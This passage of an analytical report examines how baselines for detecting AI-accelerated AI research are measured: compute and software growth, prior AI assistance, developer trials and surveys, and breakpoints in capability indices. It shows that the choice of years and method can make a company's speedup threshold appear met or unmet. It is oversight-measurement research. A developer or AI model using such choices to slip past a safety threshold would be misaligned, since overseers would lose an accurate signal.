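| Baseline | Compute growth a year | With algorithms at 2.8x | With post-training at 3x | One year's growth that counts as 2x | Compute's share, with and without post-training |
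|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2024 | 4.2x | 11.8x | 35x | about 1,200x | 40% / 58% |
| 2020–2024 | 5.0x | 14x | 42x | about 1,800x | 43% / 61% |
| 2024, using February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4x | 12.3x | 37x | about 1,400x | 41% / 59% |

The software factors are the same in every row, so the rows differ only because of compute, and the difference is small. A year in which effective compute grew 1,000x would be a 1.94x speedup against the 2018–2024 baseline and 1.85x against the 2020–2024 baseline. Part of that gap comes from switching from frontier models of all kinds to language models, rather than from the change of dates.

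Uncertainty in the inputs matters far more. If everything else stays at Anthropic's values, the range for algorithms gives a 2018–2024 baseline of 23x to 80x a year. The same 1,000x year would then be a 2.2x speedup against the lowest baseline and a 1.6x speedup against the highest. With Gundlach and colleagues' 2.1x, the baseline would be 26x. With the compute trend for the ten largest language models, it would be about 84x, though that trend starts in mid-2017. For the 2024 proxy, the interval on compute alone gives baselines from 13x to 99x.

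Davidson put compute growth at about 4x a year and algorithmic gains at about 2.5x in *AI accelerating AI progress*, slides he presented at Anthropic in September 2023, a year before the company adopted its threshold. Together these give 10x, close to the 9x in Anthropic's later example. He also considered that post-training improvements might matter as much as better pre-training algorithms, which would add a second factor of 2.5x and bring the total to 25x.

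The 35x also includes post-training, whereas Anthropic defined effective compute in the same policy by the performance of a pretrained model and planned to track it during pretraining. Someone who measured a new model at the end of pretraining and compared its growth with the 35x baseline would find that a year of average 2018–2024 progress ran at only 0.7x the baseline pace (ln 11.8 / ln 35). The comparison works only if both sides include post-training or both leave it out.

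### Compute after 2024

Until 2025, each main GPT model used more compute than the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 probably broke the pattern because OpenAI concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the AI newsletter Transformer, earlier GPT releases were each roughly a hundred times larger than the last, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to keep pace.

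Much of the newer post-training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The resulting reasoning models also use more compute at inference, because they work through long chains of steps to answer questions. Growth in pretraining compute therefore no longer captures all the compute behind a model's performance. An analyst who counts only pretraining will mistake gains from reinforcement learning compute for software progress.

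Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the shift from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024. If an analyst assigns the whole tenfold gain to that year in place of Anthropic's 3x for post-training, the 2024 baseline rises from 37x to 123x, and the speedup for a 1,000x year falls from 1.9x to 1.4x. The whole gain probably does not belong in one year, but the published data are not enough to determine how much of it does.

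Companies can also move compute between uses without buying more. Media reports analysed by Epoch AI indicate that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments and the rest for final training runs and inference. In *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI estimates that training and inference use similar amounts of compute. It expects the two to grow together, because better models make inference more valuable.

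That report also finds that runs of about 10²⁹ FLOP would be possible by 2030 on current trends. This is 5,000 times GPT-4's compute, or growth of 3x to 3.5x a year from March 2023, depending on when in 2030 the run happens. Chip sales have grown more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, after surging in 2023. Training runs can grow faster than chip sales for a while if developers give them a larger share of the chips, but not indefinitely.

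Outsiders cannot calculate the compute part of the numerator for 2026. The largest known training run on Epoch AI's list is still Grok 4, from 2025, and the leading companies do not publish the compute behind their closed models. METR had access that the public lacks. According to the website Globaia's summary of METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the company's acceleration. Without inside data, one could not distinguish a 2x that came from AI-assisted research from one that came from a much larger training run.

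### How compute growth moves the 81x line

In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithms each grow 3x a year, for 9x combined, so doubling the pace means 81x a year. If compute grows more slowly, algorithms have to improve more to reach 81x.

| Compute growth in the year | Software growth needed to reach 81x | Software speed relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81x | 4.0 times |
| 1.5x | 54x | 3.6 times |
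| 2.5x (recent growth in chip sales) | 32x | 3.2 times |
| 3x (the baseline rate) | 27x | 3.0 times |
| 5x | 16x | 2.5 times |
| 27x | 3x | 1.0 times |

In the 1.5x row, 81 / 1.5 = 54, and ln 54 / ln 3 is about 3.6. The required software speed rises slowly as compute growth falls, because the multiplier applies to logarithms. Halving compute growth from 3x to 1.5x raises the required speed by about a fifth.

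When compute keeps its baseline pace, the software speedup needed for an aggregate 2x is 1 + 1 / (software's share of baseline growth). Software supplies 60% of Anthropic's full 35x growth, so software progress has to be about 2.7 times as fast as before. Without post-training, software's share falls to 42% and the required speedup rises to 3.4 times. A baseline with heavy compute growth therefore requires a larger software speedup, so AI-driven research meets the threshold later. For a 5x threshold, software progress in the 9x example has to be nine times as fast.

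AI may not be able to deliver this much. Davidson described a pessimistic view he often heard from economists, that bottlenecks such as experiments and human approval would limit any speedup however much research labour AI supplied. In the extreme version of this view, the limit is 2x or 3x. If software progress could never be more than twice as fast, then at 3x compute growth the aggregate speedup in the 9x example would stop at 1.5x, and AI research alone would never reach the threshold. Davidson doubts that any single bottleneck is decisive, and sees a real possibility that software progress would become ten times faster once AI can do all of the research.

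Slower compute growth can also hide a large acceleration in software progress. Suppose AI triples the speed of software progress while compute growth falls to 1.5x. Effective compute then grows 27 × 1.5 = 40.5x, an aggregate speedup of about 1.7x. The company has reached Davidson's danger line for software but is still below a 2x aggregate speedup.

A company can cross the threshold by spending more on compute, with no help from AI. In the last row of the table, software progress continues at its old pace while compute grows 27x in one year. A company could achieve that growth by tripling its chips and raising the share used for its largest training run from a tenth to nine tenths. The condition on AI's role that Anthropic added in April 2026 would exclude this case, provided the people applying it can see how the company allocated its chips.

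### Counting software alone

Davidson's baseline excludes compute, so larger training runs and slower chip purchases don't directly change it. His warning sign is three years of software progress in 18 months, which occurs when software progress is twice as fast as the baseline. A threshold of 2x aggregate progress may not be reached until software progress is about three times as fast. The earlier signal is an advantage for a company worried that AI research is starting to accelerate itself.

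It is hard to know how much progress three years represents. At the 2.5x a year in Davidson's slides, the compute needed for the same performance falls by about 16x. Gundlach and colleagues' 2.1x a year gives 9x, and Ho and colleagues' 95% interval gives a range of 6x to 256x. All these rates leave out post-training, which Davidson wants to include. Anson Ho, a lead author of that 2024 estimate, has since called algorithmic progress "the least understood driver of AI progress" in a guide listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

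A company can narrow the range by measuring its past and present progress in the same way, for example by training models with old and new methods and comparing the compute they need. But the result depends on which old method it picks. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that all use the same current design, a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network works on each input. Compared with an LSTM, these models' efficiency appears to grow 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as models get larger. Compared with an ordinary transformer, they have a constant 2x advantage, so the growth rate is zero. A company that uses an old reference method for its recent progress and a newer one for the baseline could therefore find a speedup that never happened.

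Compute also affects software progress indirectly. Researchers need chips to test ideas, so a company that bought many more chips for experiments might make faster algorithmic progress without any help from AI. To separate this effect from AI's contribution, Davidson suggests surveys of staff and randomised trials that compare researchers working with and without AI tools. Having fewer chips could also slow software progress. In the 9x example, suppose that half of the baseline's software progress came from methods that help only as training runs grow. If compute growth falls to 1.5x, compute advances at 0.37 of its old pace, and software without AI at about 0.68 of its old pace (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.37). Reaching the 81x line would then require AI to multiply the speed of software research by about 5.3, instead of the 3.6 in the table.

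## AI assistance already present in the baseline period

If researchers in the baseline years already used AI tools that made them faster, the baseline pace is higher than people would have managed alone, and any later speedup measured against it understates the effect that the threshold is supposed to detect.

Suppose a company's software would have improved by 100 units in 2024 without AI, and AI tools raised that to 115. To double its 2024 pace, the company has to reach 230 units a year. If people working without AI would still manage 100, progress is then 2.3 times the no-AI pace, but the company will report a 2x speedup. If it had used a baseline from before the tools existed, it would have reported 2x at 200 units.

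How much this matters depends on how much AI helped in each year. That is hard to measure and easily mistaken for how much people used AI.

### From autocomplete to agents

GitHub's Copilot, the first widely used AI coding assistant, appeared in 2021. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, an interview study, describes such copilots as a quick way to generate snippets of code. Chatbots followed at the end of 2022. In October 2024, Google's chief executive said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. By then, AI systems could complete some AI R&D tasks, but according to Forethought they had not surpassed human experts on eight-hour coding tasks.

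Agents, which edit files and run tests with little supervision, came into wide use in 2025. Anthropic released its agent, Claude Code, in February of that year. The company says the share of its merged code written by Claude was in the "low single digits" before then and over 80% in May 2026.

The Google and Anthropic figures probably don't measure the same thing. Anthropic, a leading AI company, is unlikely to have used AI for only a few per cent of its code in the same months that Google used it for a quarter. A count that includes autocompleted lines will be much higher than one that includes only code an agent wrote.

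Neither figure is a speedup. Suppose a researcher spends 30% of the week writing code, and AI writes a quarter of that code without taking any of the researcher's time. The researcher saves 7.5% of the week, a speedup of about 1.08x. If AI writes 80% of the code, the saving is 24% and the speedup about 1.3x. Time spent reviewing and correcting the code would reduce both speedups. Faster coding may also let researchers run experiments they would otherwise have skipped, a benefit this calculation omits. AI's share of the code can also rise without any gain, for example if AI writes longer code that does the same job.

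Other measures of activity have the same problem. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's report that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026. The article presents this as three days of research output per human day, but OpenAI's own sentence is about "effort". More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed a person to step in at least once.

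### How much AI helped in 2024

The most direct estimate for 2024 comes from a very small survey described in *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025). Between November 2024 and March 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, questioned friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One optional question asked for the current multiplier on algorithmic progress due to AI assistance. The median answer from four researchers at frontier companies was 1.15x, compared with a world that had no AI released after 2022.

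Lifland later listed five answers: 1.05 to 1.1, 1.15, 1.2, 1.3 and 2. Their median is 1.2x, so the headline number depends on which answers one counts. He thought the answers were too high if anything, because people tend to underestimate how much of a gain in researchers' speed is lost before it becomes faster progress, and at least two respondents seemed not to have separated faster researchers from faster progress. The *AI 2027* scenario used only 1.05x for December 2024, relative to a slightly later comparison point. One critic thought the survey was already out of date by spring 2025 and the true speedup was nearer 2x, noting that the length of tasks AI could complete had begun to grow faster during 2024. Lifland attributed most of that change to reasoning models, not to AI speeding up the research, and no measurement settled the dispute.

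In *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), Nikola Jurkovic guesses that the chatbots and copilots of 2022–2024 made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster than if AI researchers hadn't used them, and Lifland roughly agrees. The survey median is near the middle of that range, but it isn't independent support because Lifland was involved in both the survey and the forecast.

### What the developer trials found

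METR has run the best-known randomised trials of AI coding tools. In the first, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each. The trial ran from February to June 2025, so the tools were slightly newer than those of the 2024 baseline. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), which is a speedup of 0.84x. The developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points.

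If AI had slowed AI researchers in 2024 as it slowed these developers, a 2024 baseline would be slower than the no-AI pace. Such a slowdown seems unlikely for AI research as a whole. The trial covered people maintaining large projects they already knew, where AI assistants help least, and it did not measure research progress. It is still a good reason to distrust the highest self-reports from that period.

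METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that tasks done with AI took returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and new developers 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Those are speedups of about 1.22x and 1.04x, and both intervals include no effect.

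METR regards these results as unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed withheld tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the selection bias worse. The true speedup is likely higher than the measured one. In a separate progress report, METR (2026) wrote that the new data suggest recent models cause "material acceleration". This is a stronger claim than in the February update, which described the same data as very weak evidence for the size of any increase.

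This is awkward for anyone who wants a no-AI baseline. The comparison needs people who will work without AI, and they are getting scarce.

### Estimates from 2026

METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, between February and April 2026 about how much AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median answer was a 3x gain in speed, but only 1.4x to 2x in value, depending on how METR phrased the question. Value can rise less than speed because people with AI take on jobs that would not have been worth doing before. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard of little importance in a tenth of the time.

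Respondents to one of the survey's value questions estimated their gain from AI at 2x for March 2026 and recalled a gain of 1.3x for March 2025. By these estimates, their March 2026 productivity gain is 2x against a no-AI baseline but about 1.5x (2 / 1.3) against a March 2025 baseline.

These numbers may be unreliable. METR recruited through its networks, GitHub, academic directories and social media, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. METR's own staff, who know the results of the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who claimed 10x or more on at least two questions. It could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

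Anthropic's polls of its own staff show a faster rise. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports a median productivity gain of 2x for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and a geometric mean of 4x for Claude Mythos Preview soon afterwards. He doubts the size of these gains more than the upward trend. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, puts the real gain in labour productivity at about 1.6x instead of 4x, which Todd estimates would speed up overall AI progress by about 1.2x. Anthropic estimated that even a true 4x productivity gain would speed up overall progress by less than 2x.

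Cunningham and colleagues' paper includes a method that can roughly check that shrinkage. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, a 1% gain in one input raises total research effort by 1% times that input's share of spending. Cottier and colleagues put researchers' pay at around a third of the cost of developing a model. If that share stays constant, research effort rises with the cube root of labour productivity, so a 1.6x productivity gain raises research effort 1.17x and a 4x gain raises it about 1.6x. The share would not stay constant through a change that large, but the result fits Anthropic's claim.

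Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how much research productivity rises with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025. They assume that AI's productivity gain was roughly nil at that earlier date, since studies had not conclusively found one, and use Anthropic's 4x as the gain now. This works out to about 9% a point (4 to the power 1/16 is 1.09). They calculate that AI progress would need about 15% a point to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or compute. They conclude that progress is probably not yet sustaining itself in this way, although the gain per point appears to be rising.

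Their estimate of 9% per point is probably too high, as they acknowledge, because it relies on the 4x speedup. The 4x also comes from a poll about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. If AI was already giving a 1.3x speedup in early 2025, as METR's respondents recalled, the same 4x implies about 7% per point. Assuming no AI help in early 2025 attributes to later models some gains that earlier models had already delivered.

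### Converting between 2024 and no AI

Software progress converts by multiplication:

speedup over no AI = speedup over 2024 × speedup that AI was already giving in 2024

With the survey's 1.15x, "2x over 2024" is 2.3x over no AI, and "5x over 2024" is 5.75x. The table gives the same conversions for the two ends of Jurkovic's range. The last column gives the speedup over 2024 at which a company would be working at twice its no-AI pace.

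| AI's help to software progress in 2024 | "2x over 2024", against no AI | "5x over 2024", against no AI | 2x over no AI, against 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.03x (low) | 2.06x | 5.15x | 1.94x |
| 1.15x (survey median) | 2.30x | 5.75x | 1.74x |
| 1.30x (high) | 2.60x | 6.50x | 1.54x |

At the low end, the difference is smaller than the error in any available measurement of progress. At the high end, a company that measures a 1.6x speedup over 2024 is already progressing more than twice as fast as it would without AI.

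The formula assumes that the no-AI pace has not changed since 2024. If extra staff and chips have raised it by 20%, the 2.3x becomes 2.3 / 1.2, or about 1.9x. The pace could also have fallen if good ideas have become harder to find.

Baseline labels also need checking. Kokotajlo and Lifland define their "AI R&D progress multiplier" as the speed of software progress with AI compared with the speed without it, but their test question compares a week of work using AI released after 2024 with work using none released after 2024, so "without AI" still includes the tools of 2024. They forecast that an AI able to do the job of the best human coder would speed up software progress 5x, which is close to a multiplier relative to a 2024 baseline. Relative to no post-2022 AI, it would be about 5.75x.

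### The effect on aggregate progress

AI tools sped up research in 2024 but had little effect on the growth of training compute, so the correction for AI assistance is smaller when progress includes compute. Jurkovic assumes that algorithms supplied half of all AI progress in 2024. If total progress that year is 1, compute and software each contributed 0.5. Without AI's 1.15x speedup, software would have contributed 0.5 / 1.15 = 0.43, for a total of 0.93. Aggregate progress in 2024 was therefore about 1.07x the no-AI pace (1 / 0.93), so the conversion uses 1.07 instead of 1.15.

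An aggregate "2x over 2024" is then 2.14x over no AI, and "5x" is 5.35x. Jurkovic's low estimate gives 2.03x and 5.07x, and his high estimate gives 2.26x and 5.65x. The exact split between compute and software makes little difference. In the rebuilt 2024 baseline, software supplies 41% to 59% of growth, depending on whether one counts post-training, and "2x" ranges from 2.11x to 2.17x across those shares.

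Kokotajlo and Lifland use the simpler rule that the overall speedup is about half the software speedup. This works only when the software speedup is so large that compute's contribution is negligible in comparison. Applied to a software speedup of 1.15x, the rule would imply that AI had nearly halved the pace of progress.

The software speedup implied by an aggregate threshold still needs the full correction for AI assistance in the baseline. If compute and software contribute equally to progress and compute growth stays steady, an aggregate 2x requires software progress at three times the 2024 pace, or 3.45 times the pace people would manage without AI. An aggregate 5x requires nine times the 2024 pace, or more than ten times the pace without AI.

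The rough 1.7x for Anthropic against a no-AI baseline needs the same correction, because it leaves out any help AI gave during METR's window of March 2024 to October 2025. Adding back aggregate help of 1.07x raises it to about 1.8x, and using the high estimate raises it to 1.9x. The high estimate may be the better guess because the window includes eight months after the release of Claude Code, though nobody has measured it.

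### The three periods compared

For a baseline of several years, the average amount of AI help matters. The table assumes that AI had no effect before 2023 and half as much effect in 2023 as in 2024. It also assumes that the pace without AI was the same every year. Copilot existed before 2023, but it did little beyond completing code, and the survey's comparison point allows AI tools from that period.

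| Baseline | Average AI help to software progress | "2x" against no AI | Range, low to high estimate | "5x" against no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2024 | 1.03x | 2.06x | 2.01x to 2.13x | 5.16x |
| 2020–2024 | 1.05x | 2.09x | 2.02x to 2.18x | 5.23x |
| 2024 | 1.15x | 2.30x | 2.06x to 2.60x | 5.75x |

The two longer periods include almost no AI assistance because only their last few years had useful tools. Anthropic's original period ended in early 2024, so it leaves out most of 2024, the year that contributes the most. On the same assumptions, its average speedup from AI is about 1.01x, so its "2x" was within a few hundredths of 2x the no-AI rate. These gaps are for software progress, and they would be roughly half as large for aggregate progress.

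AI assistance is therefore a weak argument against either of the longer periods. It is a stronger argument against 2024, OpenAI's choice, and would be stronger still against any baseline that includes part of 2025 or 2026.

### Which years pass Anthropic's test

Anthropic's current wording compares the new pace partly with its fastest extended progress in the absence of "significant AI contributions" to AI R&D. On the available evidence, the years up to 2022 clearly meet that condition, and 2023 very probably does. 2026 does not, because by that spring AI was writing most of Anthropic's code and even sceptical estimates of the productivity gain were well above 1x. Whether 2024 and 2025 qualify is debatable and depends on the measure used.

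All of 2024 qualifies as a baseline if the measure is the share of merged code, according to Anthropic's figures. If the software speedup must be below 10%, 2024 fails on the survey's 1.15x but qualifies on Jurkovic's low estimate. If the speedup in aggregate progress must be below 10%, 2024 qualifies on the survey figure (1.07x) and fails only on the high estimate (1.13x). The evidence for early 2025 conflicts. METR's respondents recalled a 1.3x gain, but METR's trial found a slowdown.

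Sources also differ on what counts as an AI contribution. Kokotajlo and Lifland's no-AI condition allows AI to play a "static role", such as generating synthetic training data or serving as the teacher for a smaller model. Clymer and colleagues treat AI-generated training data as one of two ways AI might speed up its own development. If such data counts, AI contributed in earlier years, including some when hardly any researchers used a coding assistant.

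A strict reading is hard to apply in practice because Anthropic's record has to cover at least three model generations, and the company released its first public Claude model in March 2023. Excluding 2024 would leave less than a year of its own public releases, so Anthropic would have to rely on unreleased models or on other companies' progress. A lenient reading that includes 2024 and part of 2025 covers enough generations, but it lets some AI help into a record that should contain little.

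Under its policy, Anthropic would choose the baseline years itself, with no outside arbiter. A reviewer who sees the unredacted risk report can publicly object to the choice.

Better evidence would leave less to judgement. METR recommends that companies ask managers or productivity researchers about the value of employees' work, rather than ask employees how much faster they are. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how much of their research spending goes on running AI models, a share that was probably small before coding agents arrived. Companies can collect most of this data for the present, but it is late to collect it for 2024. OpenAI, whose thresholds refer to that year, has tracked experiments per researcher only since January 2025, according to Kahn.

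## Changes of pace: breakpoints, averages and short periods

AI tools may have raised the pace of software progress in 2024 by 3% to 30%. On Epoch AI's index, the overall pace of frontier progress nearly doubled that year. Moving the start or end of a baseline period by a few months can therefore change the baseline pace more than any correction for AI assistance would.

### Averaging a pace that changes

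Suppose an index rises 8 points a year for two years and 16 points in the third. The three-year average is about 10.7 points, which was not the pace in any of the three years. If the index rises another 16 points in the fourth year, the pace has not changed since the third. But the multiplier for the fourth year is 2 against the first two years, 1.5 against the three-year average and 1 against the third year. When a baseline period spans a speedup, the multiplier stays above 1 for as long as the faster pace lasts.

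Averaging growth in effective compute takes more care, because yearly growth factors multiply. If effective compute grows 10x, 10x and 100x in three successive years, the total is 10,000x, and the average yearly growth is the cube root of that, about 21.5x. The arithmetic mean would overstate it at 40x. Doubling the pace squares the yearly factor, so this mistake would raise the threshold for a 2x speedup from about 460x a year to 1,600x.

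An analyst can also take the average in two ways, either by dividing the total gain by the number of years, which uses only the first and last values, or by fitting a straight line through all the values and taking its slope. The two methods agree when progress is steady and can differ a lot when it is not. The growth rates for compute and algorithms behind Anthropic's 35x a year are slopes. An analyst can also let a fitted line bend, and the date of the bend is called a breakpoint.

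### The bend in Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI builds its index from 41 benchmarks and estimates each one's difficulty using models tested on several of them. Models score higher for doing well on harder benchmarks, so the index can keep rising after models have reached the top of the older ones. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the scale by convention, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, and places all other scores relative to those two.

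To look for a change of pace, Epoch AI scored 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that beat every earlier model. It then fitted two straight lines that had to meet at the breakpoint. It tried 5,000 candidate dates, leaving out the two ends of the period, and chose the one with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The index rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a speedup of 1.85x.

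Two lines almost always fit better than one, so Epoch AI also compared the fits with AIC and BIC, two criteria that penalise extra parameters. Both favoured the bend, though BIC did so only moderately, by a factor of 5.7. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line beat the straight one 90% of the time on AIC and about 80% of the time on BIC. The 90% intervals are wide:

| Quantity | Central estimate | 90% interval |
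|---|---|---|
| Pace before the breakpoint | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Pace after the breakpoint | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Speedup | 1.85x | 1.3x to 3.1x |
| Date of the breakpoint | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

Twice the earlier pace is 16.7 points a year on the central estimate and 12 to 22 across the interval. The pace after April 2024 already falls within that range. A company that took its baseline from before then could have found the whole frontier advancing at roughly 2x by the end of 2025, regardless of how much AI had contributed to the research.

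The date of the bend is less certain than the fact that there was one. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, after the interval ends. The fit uses two lines that must meet, so it cannot represent a sudden jump, and its steeper line may start early to reach the higher scores. The date given to one model probably contributed as well. The scores behind this fit include Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3, dated May 2024, but a later edition from Epoch AI separates a May version, at 127.2, from a September version, at 132.7.

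Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a broader test. It compares how well eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity at a finite date, predict later data. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, measured its errors over the following six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. It used four measures: its own index, the logarithm of METR's task lengths, an index of maths benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

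Progress sped up on three of the four measures. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted these three best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate. WeirdML followed a single straight line, but only about a year of its data predates reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

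### Four ways of preparing the same scores

Even with the scores settled, an analyst has to decide which of them to put into the fit. Epoch AI tried four options.

The usual selection rule keeps each model that set a record on release. Each record counts once, so a period with many records influences the trend line more than a period with few.

Another keeps the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and drops minor variants.

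A third option uses the best score available on each day. GPT-4's March 2023 score remained the highest for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it by 0.3 points, so this option produces a flat line for almost a year.

The last joins successive records with straight lines instead, so that more frequent releases do not look like faster progress.

Epoch AI found that its main conclusions held under all four. Progress on the index, METR's task lengths and the maths benchmarks sped up each time, while progress on WeirdML did not. This agreement is good evidence that something changed in 2024. Setting a threshold also requires the size of the change, and estimates of that vary considerably across methods and curves.

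### How fragile a one-year baseline is

OpenAI measures its thresholds against 2024, when progress sped up late in the year. In the September 2026 edition of Epoch AI's scores, the best score at the start of 2024 was GPT-4's 126.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised it to 130.0 in June, and it stayed there until 11 September. That is a gain of 3.8 points in a little over eight months, or about 5.5 points a year. Then o1-mini reached 136.6 on 12 September and o1 reached 142.7 on 17 December. Over the full year, the best score rose 16.5 points, about three times the earlier rate.

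There are other reasonable ways to measure the same year. The last column of the table shows the speedup each baseline implies for a frontier moving at 14 points a year, Epoch AI's estimate of the pace since September 2024.

| How the 2024 pace is measured | Points a year | Pace that counts as 2x | Speedup of a steady 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score, 1 January to 11 September | 5.5 | 11 | 2.6x |
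| Best score, full year, if OpenAI had released o1 in January 2025 | 10.5 | 21 | 1.3x |
| Epoch AI's two trend lines, including the jump between them | 13.4 | 27 | 1.0x |
| Best score, full year | 16.5 | 33 | 0.8x |
| A straight line through the year's six record scores | 21 | 42 | 0.7x |

The same present-day pace can therefore count as a clear 2x or as a slowdown. The second row is the most worrying. OpenAI released o1 two weeks before the end of the year, and a two-week delay would have cut the baseline by more than a third with no change in the research. Relabelling has a similar effect. In the older edition, where Gemini 1.5 Pro is dated May, the pace over the first eight months is 9.4 points a year instead of 5.5.

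A longer period reduces the effect of the two-week delay but doesn't eliminate it. From the start of 2022 to the end of 2024, the best score in the older edition rose 11.1 points a year, or 9.1 without o1. The delay changes this baseline by 18%, compared with 37% for 2024 alone.

### Task lengths as a cross-check

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The pace since 2024 is 2.2x the pace since 2019 but about 1.5x the pace since 2023. Both ratios understate the change, because the longer periods also include the faster growth since 2024.

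In March 2026, METR changed its modelling assumptions, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. This has little effect on the trend, because cutting the newest task length by 20% removes about a third of a doubling out of nearly eight since the start of 2024. The doubling time would rise from 89 days to roughly 93. Using an earlier version of METR's data, Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration of 40%, which it dated to October 2024.

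The 2024 baseline is somewhat less sensitive to the end date on this measure. In that earlier version, the longest task length was 8.6 minutes at the start of the year, 18.7 minutes in June and 39 minutes in December. It doubled every 226 days from the start of the year to early September and every 167 days over the full year. These doubling times differ by a factor of 1.35, compared with 3 on the index.

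### Why the pace changed in 2024

The leading explanation is reinforcement learning. Developers scaled it up in 2024, within a few months of the first reasoning models and heavier use of compute at inference. Epoch AI doesn't try to separate the effects of these changes. All three favour tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as programming and maths, and the three measures that sped up consist largely of such tasks.

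People who accept this explanation disagree about whether the faster pace will last. Reinforcement learning used little compute at first, so scaling it up added little to the total. Epoch AI's notes on training compute suggest that OpenAI spent about a tenth as much compute on reinforcement learning for o3 as on pretraining, and that the figure for xAI's Grok 4 was between a tenth and parity. A tenfold increase from a tenth to parity makes total training compute only 1.8 times as large, but another tenfold increase would multiply that total by 5.5. After that, reinforcement learning can grow no faster than total compute, and progress might return to roughly its old rate.

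METR's data hint at this. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, looks at the tasks that models complete 80% of the time instead of half the time. It describes stagnation after GPT-4, rapid improvement as developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and a return to the earlier slope after o3. The post bases this on reading a chart by eye, and it doesn't rule out that task lengths now follow effective compute more closely than they used to.

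The case for a lasting trend rests on later results. Epoch AI finds that the index has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, within a point of the trend line. The faster growth had then lasted 21 months, which is long for a burst, although the extra compute could have been arriving throughout.

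AI's help with research probably explains little of the 2024 acceleration. Progress sped up about ten months before Anthropic released Claude Code, and estimates of AI's help in 2024 imply that it raised aggregate progress by 1.5% to 13%, while Epoch AI's index shows an 85% increase in pace. The faster pace of late 2024 therefore mostly belongs in a no-AI baseline. Anthropic's baseline, the fastest extended progress without significant AI help, would then be nearer 15 points a year than 8 on Epoch AI's index, and double that pace would be 31 points a year instead of 17.

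The fast period may not count as "extended", since Anthropic requires at least three model generations. If AI's contributions became significant in early 2025, the fast period before that lasted about nine months, which is probably too short. If they became significant only in late 2025, it lasted a year and a half and would qualify. The breakpoint and the date when AI's contributions became significant therefore have to be decided together.

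A more sceptical explanation is that the speedup comes largely from what the tests measure. Developers train for popular benchmarks. Epoch AI's index and METR's tasks both favour skills that reinforcement learning improves, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. WeirdML, which developers had less reason to target, is the only measure on which progress did not speed up. Epoch AI acknowledges that progress on tasks that are hard to check may not have accelerated in the same way.

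### What the indices cannot measure

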